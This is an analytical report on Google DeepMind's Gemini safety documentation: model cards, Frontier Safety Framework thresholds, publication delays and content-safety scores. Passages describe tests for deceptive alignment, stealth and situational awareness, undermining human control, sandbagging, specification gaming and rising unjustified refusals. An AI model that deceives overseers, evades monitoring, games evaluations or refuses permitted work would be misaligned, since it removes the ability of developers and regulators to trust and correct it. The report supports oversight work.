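# Safety content in Google DeepMind's Gemini documentation, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

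## The documents and what each one contains

Gemini is a family of large AI models developed by Google's research division, Google DeepMind. The models are multimodal, meaning they take in images, audio and video as well as text. Gemini 1.0, the first generation, came out in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for wide use and Nano for running on phones and similar devices. Gemini 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3 followed, and in October 2026 Google published a model card and a long safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

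Google has written about the safety of the Gemini models from the start, in several kinds of document and under two headings, content safety and dangerous capabilities. Content safety concerns what a model produces for its users. Google's policies prohibit content such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Dangerous capabilities are those that could allow a model to help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or to escape human control. Google tests and reports on the two separately because a model can behave well on ordinary topics and still be able to break into a server.

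### Technical reports, model cards and framework reports

The technical report is the oldest kind of document. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which documents a version of Gemini 2.5 that tries several lines of reasoning in parallel, likens technical reports to academic papers and says they describe a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the report on Gemini 1.0, fits that description. It covers the architecture, the chips, the training data and many benchmark scores, and treats "responsible deployment" (impact assessments, content policies, evaluations, mitigations) as one topic among many. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, gives safety more room, in a chapter that comes directly after an account of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon.

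A model card is shorter and has a more fixed format. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the web page that collects them, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. The cards open with nearly the same words, from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The opening says that the card provides essential information, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and that Google may update it. The rest of the card has set headings for training data, hardware, benchmark scores, intended uses and safety tests.

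In the spring of 2025, Google settled how model cards and technical reports should fit together. In the 2.5 Pro Preview card, it promised one detailed technical report per model family, to follow once the 2.5 series reached general availability. General availability is Google's label for a full release, as opposed to an "experimental" or "preview" one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed through all three stages between March and June. Until the technical report came out, the card was the main public account of the model's safety tests. Google published the first 2.5 Pro card late, which Fortune (2025) treated as an apparent breach of the company's promises to governments. When the card appeared, a Google spokesperson repeated to Fortune that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family".

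With Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google moved its results on dangerous capabilities into a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report sets out how Google thinks each kind of severe harm might come about, what the tests found in each area, what outside testers found, and which safeguards Google has put in place. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) keeps a one-page summary and a link. Google DeepMind's page about the framework describes the same division, with full results and mitigation plans in the safety reports and summaries in the model cards. For Gemini 4 Argon, the separate document became the broader *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes the framework assessment as one part.

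### Development and assurance evaluations

Most of the content-safety results come from two sorts of test. Development evaluations are automated and human tests that the model team uses during and after training to track progress and fix problems. Assurance evaluations are run by evaluators outside the model team to inform the decision to release. The 2.5 technical report calls them "arms-length". The evaluators give the model team high-level findings but withhold the prompts to prevent overfitting. If the team knew the prompts, it could tune the model to them, even unintentionally, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

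Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the assurance results for the 2.5 models before release. "Assurance" therefore means independence from the model team but not from Google.

Google listed red teaming and assurance evaluations separately in the 2.5 cards, but the term "assurance evaluations" no longer appears in the Gemini 3 Pro card. There, Google lists human red teaming, in which specialists from outside the model team try to make the model misbehave, and "Ethics & Safety Reviews", which it doesn't describe further. Google does not explain in the card whether the assurance tests stopped or continued under another name, so this part of the record is hard to compare across generations.

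### Critical capability levels and alert thresholds

Dangerous-capability evaluations take their terms from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks, currently in version 3.1 (2026). The central term is the critical capability level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a disaster, then determines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

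Google can still release a model that reaches a CCL, but it must first judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must support that judgement with a safety case, a written argument that others can assess. The judgement may take account of what rival models can already do. Google reasons that its own release adds less risk if a comparable model with weaker safeguards is already on the market.

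Google tests its models at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold below the CCL to warn it before a model gets there. According to the 2.5 technical report, a model that stays under the threshold is unlikely to reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. This assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. A sudden jump between two rounds could carry a model past both the threshold and the CCL, so Google also tests when it sees or expects exceptional progress. When a model crosses the threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for cyberattacks, Google starts a response plan, which in that case meant more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

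In the 2.5 documents, Google places its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it places them "marginally earlier". If the new wording reflects practice, a model that stays under its alert threshold in 2026 may be closer to the CCL than a model that did so in 2025. Google can also raise a threshold after a model has crossed it, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant.

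Google's tests can also leave open whether a model has reached a CCL. The Gemini 3 Pro FSF report explains that Google allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it applies safeguards as though the model might have.

Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of harm that is "significant but not severe". A model at a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case.

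### How the framework changed

Google published version 1.0 of the framework on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 2.0, which governed the tests of Gemini 2.5, covered four risk areas: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), cybersecurity, machine learning research and development, and deceptive alignment (the risk that a model undermines human control while hiding that it does so). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, the large-scale misuse of a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour. It also turned deceptive alignment into an "exploratory" area called misalignment. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine learning research.

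The levels also changed, so "CCL not reached" does not mean the same thing in every document. Under version 2.0, a model reached the "uplift" level for cyberattacks if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. A separate "autonomy" level covered models that could carry out end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations at drastically lower cost. The Gemini 3 Pro documents have one cyber level, for enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and in version 3.1 Google measures that uplift against a world without generative AI. The definitions no longer include the factor of ten or the example of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which once illustrated the level for accelerating AI research.

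In the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report, Google defends the change by arguing that the revised method focuses more on the extra harm a model would cause in the real world and less on its ability in isolation. This argument has some merit, since a high score on a hacking exercise matters little if the model doesn't help real attackers get further. But an outsider can check a tenfold cost reduction, at least in principle, far more easily than "additional expected harm". The change also affected which models reached the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it under version 2.0, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not under version 3.0. Google discusses this difference in the context of better calibration to real harm.

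The 2025 documents had two CCLs for misalignment, both based on "instrumental reasoning". A model reached Level 1 if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out its significantly undermining human control. Level 2 applied to models that could do the same even under monitoring. Version 3.1 keeps the Level 1 definition almost word for word but makes it a TCL, which is a lower rank, and has no counterpart to Level 2. In 2025 Google set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk at either misalignment level, because it considered the research too young. A model that reaches the new TCL must undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google.

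The framework does not require a public report on each model. Its disclosure section covers cases where a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In those cases, Google "aims" to share information with government authorities and may consider telling other organisations.

### Dates and lengths

The table lists the main documents in order. Page counts leave out covers and include pages that are only partly about the subject. "Updated" marks the latest revision on Google DeepMind's list, which can be later than the first publication. A dash marks a missing figure.

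| Document | Model release | Document date | Pages | All safety pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 technical report, first version | December 2023 | December 2023 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 1.5 technical report | 2024 | 2024 | over 90 | — | — |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash card | — | updated 15 April 2025 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card | March 2025 (experimental), May 2025 (preview) | updated 9 May 2025 | 17 | 13 (pp. 5–17) | 10 (pp. 8–17) |
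| Gemini 2.5 technical report | June 2025 (general availability) | 17 June 2025 | over 40 | 21 (pp. 17–37) | 10 (pp. 26–35), plus outside tests (pp. 35–37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, later version | June 2025 (general availability) | updated 27 June 2025 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card | August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 19 | 16 (pp. 5–20) | 14 (pp. 7–20) |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 8 | 4 (pp. 5–8) | 1 (p. 8) |
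| Gemini 3 Pro FSF report | November 2025 | November 2025 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card | February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash cards | 2026 | updated 3 March to 2 September 2026 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon card | October 2026 | updated 13 October 2026 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | October 2026 | October 2026 | at least 92 | at least 88 (from p. 5) | at least 80 (from p. 13) |

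The Deep Think card has 14 pages on dangerous capabilities. The Gemini 3 Pro card, published three months later, has only one, because the material moved to the 25-page FSF report. That one page reproduces the report's summary table. Together, the two Gemini 3 Pro documents contain nearly twice as much on dangerous capabilities as the Deep Think card did, but someone who reads only the Gemini 3 Pro card gets the verdicts and a few scores without the methods behind them.

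Page counts are a rough measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also put the 2.5 Pro card at 17 pages, but counted two pages on safety and eight on frontier risk, slightly fewer than the table does. The institute also noted a linked 45-page paper on tests of stealth and situational awareness, so some of the detail was outside the card. Length can also be padding, as in the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report, where more than a page is a sample of the model's reasoning about whether dolphins, penguins and hawks swim better than they fly.

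The two oldest reports each have a model card in an appendix, and both reports exist in several versions. In a footnote to the December 2023 version of the 1.0 report, the Gemini Team says it will update the report "with more details" before Gemini Ultra becomes generally available. The team mentions evaluations and harm mitigation in the introduction, but no tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Safety Framework did not appear until five months later. Any dangerous-capability result in a later version of the 1.0 report therefore cannot count as something Google disclosed at launch.

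The 2.5 Pro Preview card compares Google's newer models with cyberattack scores "published in the Gemini 1.5 report", so the technical reports included dangerous-capability scores by Gemini 1.5 at the latest. The 2.5 technical report also refers back to the 1.5 report for Google's programme of testing by outside groups.

Cards have since become the routine document. By 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind listed 28 cards under the Gemini heading, 16 of them dated 2026, many for small, audio or image models. The list has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to a note, although the 2.5 documents include its test results for comparison. Argon is the only Gemini 4 model with a card on the list, which has none for Gemini 4 Neon.

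### The chapter plan of the Argon report

The Argon report opens with an introduction and an executive summary, then covers safeguards for five pages before describing any tests. These pages discuss training, interventions while the model is running, monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts. They also discuss AI control, meaning measures meant to contain a model even if its aims have gone wrong, and a trusted-access arrangement called the Fairwind Program.

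The frontier safety chapter begins on page 13 with an overview of the framework assessment, elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability in a test) and the work with outside testers. The misuse assessment follows, with 12 pages on CBRN, seven on cyberattacks and 15 on harmful manipulation. Each of these areas had two or three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report. Each now has its own threat models, CCL assessment and section on independent external testing. The CBRN part also has a TCL assessment and a section on whether the model detected that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

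Another eight pages cover tests of the misuse safeguards. Google divides the tests into coverage, for cyberattacks and CBRN, and adversarial robustness, which includes how it rates the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The Gemini 3 Pro report covers such tests in much less detail. Google describes its filters and training and says that red teams continually test them, but gives no success rates.

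The section on loss of control starts on page 63 and is the longest, at 30 pages or more. The Gemini 3 Pro report has about five pages on AI research and misalignment. Google first assesses the model against the relevant CCLs and TCLs. It then makes two "holistic" assessments, one of the risks from automating AI research and one of loss of control as a whole, and sets out the key assumptions in a section of their own. The alignment assessment begins on page 90. After the overview, it first covers specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, along with cheating and overreach.

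## When the documents appeared and how they were revised

Google published some Gemini safety documents on release day and others weeks or months later, and it has replaced several with newer versions. People outside the company cannot use a late document to judge a model during its first weeks in public use, even if the document is accurate. The dates also matter because Google has made public promises about such reports since 2023 and has had legal duties since 2025.

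### Promises and legal duties

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. As set out in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), they promised internal and external red teaming in areas including biological and cyber risks, and a public report on every significant new release. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the list of what each report should cover: safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them), important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

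According to the copy in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised in 2025 as the leader on common benchmarks, almost certainly met that condition.

Google and 15 other companies signed a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists eight commitments, three of which concern reporting. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The seventh is to be open with the public about how the company carries out the other commitments, unless openness would increase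 risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The eighth is to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the company's models, "if at all".

Neither set of promises included a publication deadline. The Seoul signatories had to assess the risks before deployment but could report on the assessment later. A company could therefore publish weeks after a release and still maintain that it had kept its promises, as Google did in 2025.

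California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify what they remove. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

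The European Union's rules require less public disclosure. Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A signatory gives the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each of its most advanced models by the time the model goes on the market. If the company submits a shorter interim report on time, it may submit the full one up to 15 business days later.

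The public may see much less than regulators do. Under the Code, companies need to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company can therefore comply by writing a detailed report that only regulators read. The AI Act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. Readers can conclude less from a thin Gemini card published since then, because the AI Office may have received far more. Google titled the Argon document "Safety & Security Report", which is close to the Code's term, so it may have written the document with the Code in mind.

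### Gemini 2.5 Pro, version by version

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, before either SB 53 or the Code was in force. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release, "including" with development and assurance evaluations, and that model cards were "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, but the word "including" does not rule them out.

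Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It has seven numbered pages, about two of them on safety. Google listed evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it had run but gave no results and did not say whether the model had reached a critical capability level. In the introduction, Google instead promised to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

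Google published the results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version, as TIME reported. The campaign group PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the same date and notes that the new version mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. The most important result was that the model had crossed Google's early-warning alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which users had no way of knowing until the new card appeared.

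Google revised the card again on 9 May because it had released an updated model, "Preview (05-06)". By then it had removed the promise of separate reports from the introduction. Google had arguably delivered the report that was "coming soon" by putting the results in the card itself. It gave no reason for dropping the promise of "regular cadences", and it did not publish a separate report of this kind until half a year later, for Gemini 3 Pro.

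In April, Google wrote that its evaluations and red teaming took place "prior to release". In May, it described the same activities without those words and moved the framework tests out of the list into their own section. It also added a list of the harmful content its policies prohibit. It recalculated the model's result on a set of AI research tasks, using the method of the evaluation group METR, and replaced the results on stealth and situational awareness with ones from newer versions of the tests. The automated content-safety scores for the March model changed too.

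The May card is hard to follow as a result. Google mostly left the old text in place and added paragraphs headed "Update" below it. In the section on deceptive alignment, the old text mentions Google's plan to publish details in an upcoming paper, and the update a few lines down cites the finished paper. A footnote explains that the model formerly called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", but much of the text still uses the old name for results from the March model.

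Google recorded some of these revisions in footnotes and update paragraphs, but it provided no full list of changes. It published the new versions at the same web address as the old ones, so a reader who followed Google's link after 9 May would have found no mention of the earlier promise. PauseAI's timeline links to copies of the file that the Internet Archive saved on different days.

Google published the technical report on the 2.5 models on 17 June, 84 days after the first release. The material on dangerous capabilities moved from the May card into this longer document and takes up as many pages there. Google updated the card once more on 27 June.

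### The criticism and Google's replies

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticised Google twice in April 2025. Before the card appeared, Bankston told Fortune that such delays were especially disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. After it appeared, Bankston called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Bankston said the missing results might mean either that Google had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or that it had a new policy of holding results back until all Google users had the model. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

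The cards do not show which explanation is right. Read literally, the April card supports Google, because it lists the framework tests among the evaluations Google held "prior to release". But Google dropped that phrase in May, and neither version gives the dates of the tests, which would have answered Bankston's question. Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level, which would have been a reason to release the model before the new tests were complete.

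On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to state which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

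Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Google also told TIME that the other testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google gave the institute access to the model only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute's findings cannot have influenced the decision to release it.

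PauseAI's analysis is more careful than the headlines. The group accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment, which concerns assessment before deployment. The evidence supports little more than that, since Google says it tested the model before release and the commitment sets no publication date. PauseAI also accuses Google of explicitly breaching the eighth commitment, on explaining the role of outsiders, and this charge is better supported. Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about government testing in April, and its update of 28 April didn't name the testers. TIME got an answer only in late August, five months after the release. The eighth commitment has no deadline and doesn't explicitly require names, but explaining only after months of questions from reporters is a weak way to keep a promise of openness.

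Other companies also released AI products before publishing safety reports for them. TIME noted that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with the first 2.5 Pro card, and that by late August xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

### The argument from "experimental" releases

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's most specific defence on 3 April 2025, telling TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card with the production launch. An experimental release, Doshi said, was meant to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it.

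A company that expects to revise a model soon may have a practical reason to wait, so that it can document the model once and properly. Google replaced the March model within six weeks, and the patched card of 9 May shows how quickly a document about a changing model becomes confusing.

But a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME, so the release was not limited in any ordinary sense. Google had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", and by mid-April it was also making the model widely available to US college students. If a model can help with cyberattacks, the danger depends on who can use it and what safeguards are in place, and calling it "experimental" changes neither. The parliamentarians made the same objection in their letter. One of them, Steven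 Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to experiment and report back when the brakes fail.

Google also changed the model's label without changing the model. It published the card of 16 April under the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but the benchmark scores in it come from the experimental model of 25 March, which had no card at first. The card's timing counts a little in Google's favour, since by Doshi's account it could have waited for the production launch, and Google published it about two months before general availability.

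Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025, but TechCrunch noted in the same article of 3 April that it had no card either. The experimental label cannot explain that omission, because the model was already in full release.

SB 53's definition of deployment is close to the one the parliamentarians asked for. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google would have difficulty arguing that this exception covers an experimental release of a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, even though it collects feedback from them.

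### The lag for each generation

The table compares the first use outside Google with the first safety document. Where Google released a model in stages, it gives both dates.

| Model | First outside access | First safety document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 (Pro), February 2024 (Ultra) | Technical report, December 2023 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited preview) | Technical report, February 2024 | None |
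| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental), 5 February 2025 (general availability) | Card, between 3 and 15 April 2025 | 113–125 days, or 57–69 from general availability |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | Card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days, or 34 to the first dangerous-capability results |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 (preview) | Card, 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected cyber defenders), 13 October 2026 (wider release) | Card and safety report, 13 October 2026 | 13 days, or none from the wider release |

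Google documented the first two generations of Gemini promptly. It published the Gemini 1.0 report about two months before the public could use Ultra, the largest model, though the report's first version had no results on dangerous capabilities. The long delays came between December 2024 and April 2025, when Google released models as "experimental" and documented them later.

The improvement started four weeks before the parliamentarians wrote their letter, when Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, the same day it released the model to subscribers. The criticism from April may have contributed, as may the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, but the dates alone don't show whether either did. Google also published the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the first day, even though it called the release a preview, so it no longer treated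 an early stage as a reason to wait.

On 30 September 2026, before releasing Argon to the public, Google gave it to the vetted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program, which more than 650 organisations had joined, according to Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. These members received a version without the usual cyber safeguards so that they could find and repair weaknesses in software. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google said it was still adjusting its safeguards for the public release with feedback from early testers, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release.

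On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses through its API and to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). On the same day, it published the long safety report and a blog post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), so ordinary users had both documents from their first day of access.

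The 13 days before that are much less troubling than the 22 days without a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the users were vetted organisations and a report written on 30 September would have described safeguards that Google was still changing. But these organisations received the version with the fewest restrictions on hacking. SB 53 could also apply to this early access, since the organisations were third parties and many were using Argon for their own security work. If the early access counts as deployment, and if Argon's training exceeded 10^26 operations, Google had to publish a transparency report on 30 September. The card's date doesn't show whether Google did, because an earlier version may have existed.

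Thousands of Google employees were also using Argon by 30 September, Riley reported. The lags in the table don't include use inside the company, which can begin long before a release. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they agree on another schedule, but they do not have to publish the summary.

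## Automated scores for harmful content

Most figures on everyday content safety in Google's model cards come from automated development evaluations. Google sends the model a set of prompts, and an automated grader called an "autorater" checks the answers against Google's content policies. The share of answers that break a policy is the violation rate. Google measures it separately for text prompts, prompts in several languages and prompts that include an image.

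Two further scores balance those for policy violations, because a model that refused every request would never break a content policy but would be useless. One rates the tone of the model's refusals. The other, called "instruction following" in the 2.5 cards, measures whether the model does what users ask while staying safe. In its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google named the problems these scores address, needless refusals and a "preachy" tone, as the model's main safety limitations.

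In the Pro and Flash cards from April 2025 on, Google gives the five scores in a short table, but only as percentage changes in violations from an earlier model. It doesn't report how many violations there were.

### What a change leaves out

Google describes the figures as "absolute" percentage increases or decreases. This normally means percentage points (the new rate minus the old one), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) labels them that way. A score of −7.0% therefore means that the violation rate fell by 7 percentage points, not that 7% of the violations disappeared. The invented figures below show two pairs of models that would get the same score.

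| Invented example | Old model, violations per 1,000 prompts | New model, violations per 1,000 prompts | Score in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 80 | 10 | −7.0% |
| Pair B | 400 | 330 | −7.0% |

The new model breaks policy an eighth as often as the old one in pair A, but it still breaks policy on a third of the prompts in pair B.

In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google reports a text safety score of −10.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these are percentage points, the grader must have counted violations in at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on that test, since a rate cannot fall below zero. Seven months earlier, Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "low violation rates". The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one concerned the March version of the model and came from different tests and prompts. Some of the answers that the grader flagged in November may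 also have been harmless. Readers cannot work out the actual rate from either statement.

### One model, two sets of scores

Google published two sets of scores for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one in April and one in May. Both compare it with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 002.

| Test | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Multilingual safety | −2.1% | −2.14% |
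| Image-to-text safety | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Instruction following | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google had changed the tests in the meantime, but not the two models. In the May card, Google says that it keeps refining the autorater to reduce false positives (harmless answers that the autorater flags) and false negatives (harmful answers that it misses), and that it also updates the prompts. Google warns that the new results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

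The revision substantially changed three of the scores. The safety gain on images, the largest in April, had almost vanished in May, while the gain on text had nearly doubled and the gain on instruction following had shrunk to about a third of its April size. The multilingual and tone scores hardly changed, which suggests that Google had revised only some of the tests, although its warning covers all of them.

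The May figures are probably more accurate because they come from a grader that makes fewer mistakes. But Google gives no error rate for either version of the grader, so outsiders can't tell how much more accurate they are. The cards also omit the number of prompts and any margin of error. Revising the grader alone shifted the text and image scores by 3.4 points each, which is more than many of the differences between models that Google reported in 2026.

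Comparisons within one card are more reliable. The May card also covers the updated preview of 6 May, using the same tests and baseline, so readers can compare the two versions directly. Compared with the March version, the update had 1.6 points fewer violations on text, 2.0 points fewer on images, and about a quarter of a point more in the multilingual test.

### The moving baseline

Google changes the baseline with nearly every release. It compared Gemini 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro, then 3.1 Pro with 3 Pro. For the cheaper and faster Flash models, the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), 2.5 Flash in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, and 3 Flash in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). The card for 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) each use the previous Flash model. For the smallest models, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* uses 2.5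 Flash-Lite as the baseline.

In the table's three safety columns, a minus sign means fewer violations. Higher is better for tone and instruction following, and lower is better for unjustified refusals.

| Model | Baseline | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Instruction following | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06) | 1.5 Pro 002 | −8.6 | −1.87 | −2.8 | +7.9 | +10.9 | — |
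| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | — | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | — | −0.08 |
| 2.5 Flash (full release) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | +33.5 | — |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | — | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | — | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | — | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | — | +0.84 |
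| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | — | +1.1 |

The changes in a column can be added to give the total change across several models only if the tests stay the same. Suppose three successive models have violation rates *a*, *b* and *c*. The two cards would then give *b* − *a* and *c* − *b*, which add up to *c* − *a* only if *b* is the same number in both cards. Google repeats its warning about comparability in card after card, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the middle model may well have one rate as the new model and another as the baseline a few months later. The Pro chain has a further gap, because the cards of April and May 2025 covered previews, while the 2.5 Pro in the November comparison was presumably the finished model.

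By Google's own scores, each Flash model since 3.5 has had slightly more unjustified refusals than its predecessor. Each increase was about a point or less, and Google calls refusals "low" in each card. The four increases add up to about three points. That sum doesn't prove that refusals have drifted upward, but it is a reason to ask whether they have. A slow drift is easy to miss when each model is compared with the one before it and only has to be about as good.

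In the multilingual safety tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash's violation rate was 5.45 points lower than its predecessor's, and Google DeepMind wrote that it "outperforms" the older model. Two releases later the rate rose by 5.4 points, and Google DeepMind wrote that performance had "regressed slightly". Calling only the second change slight is inconsistent, because the two were nearly the same size. If the tests were stable over those weeks, nearly all of the July gain had gone by September.

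Google's summary in the 3.1 Pro card is also generous. Google writes that the model "outperforms" 3 Pro on both safety and tone, though two of the three safety scores are marginally worse and tone improved by 0.02 points. The same paragraph more fairly calls the results "consistent" with those of 3 Pro. In the August 2026 card for 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind writes that the new model "performs similarly", which matches the figures.

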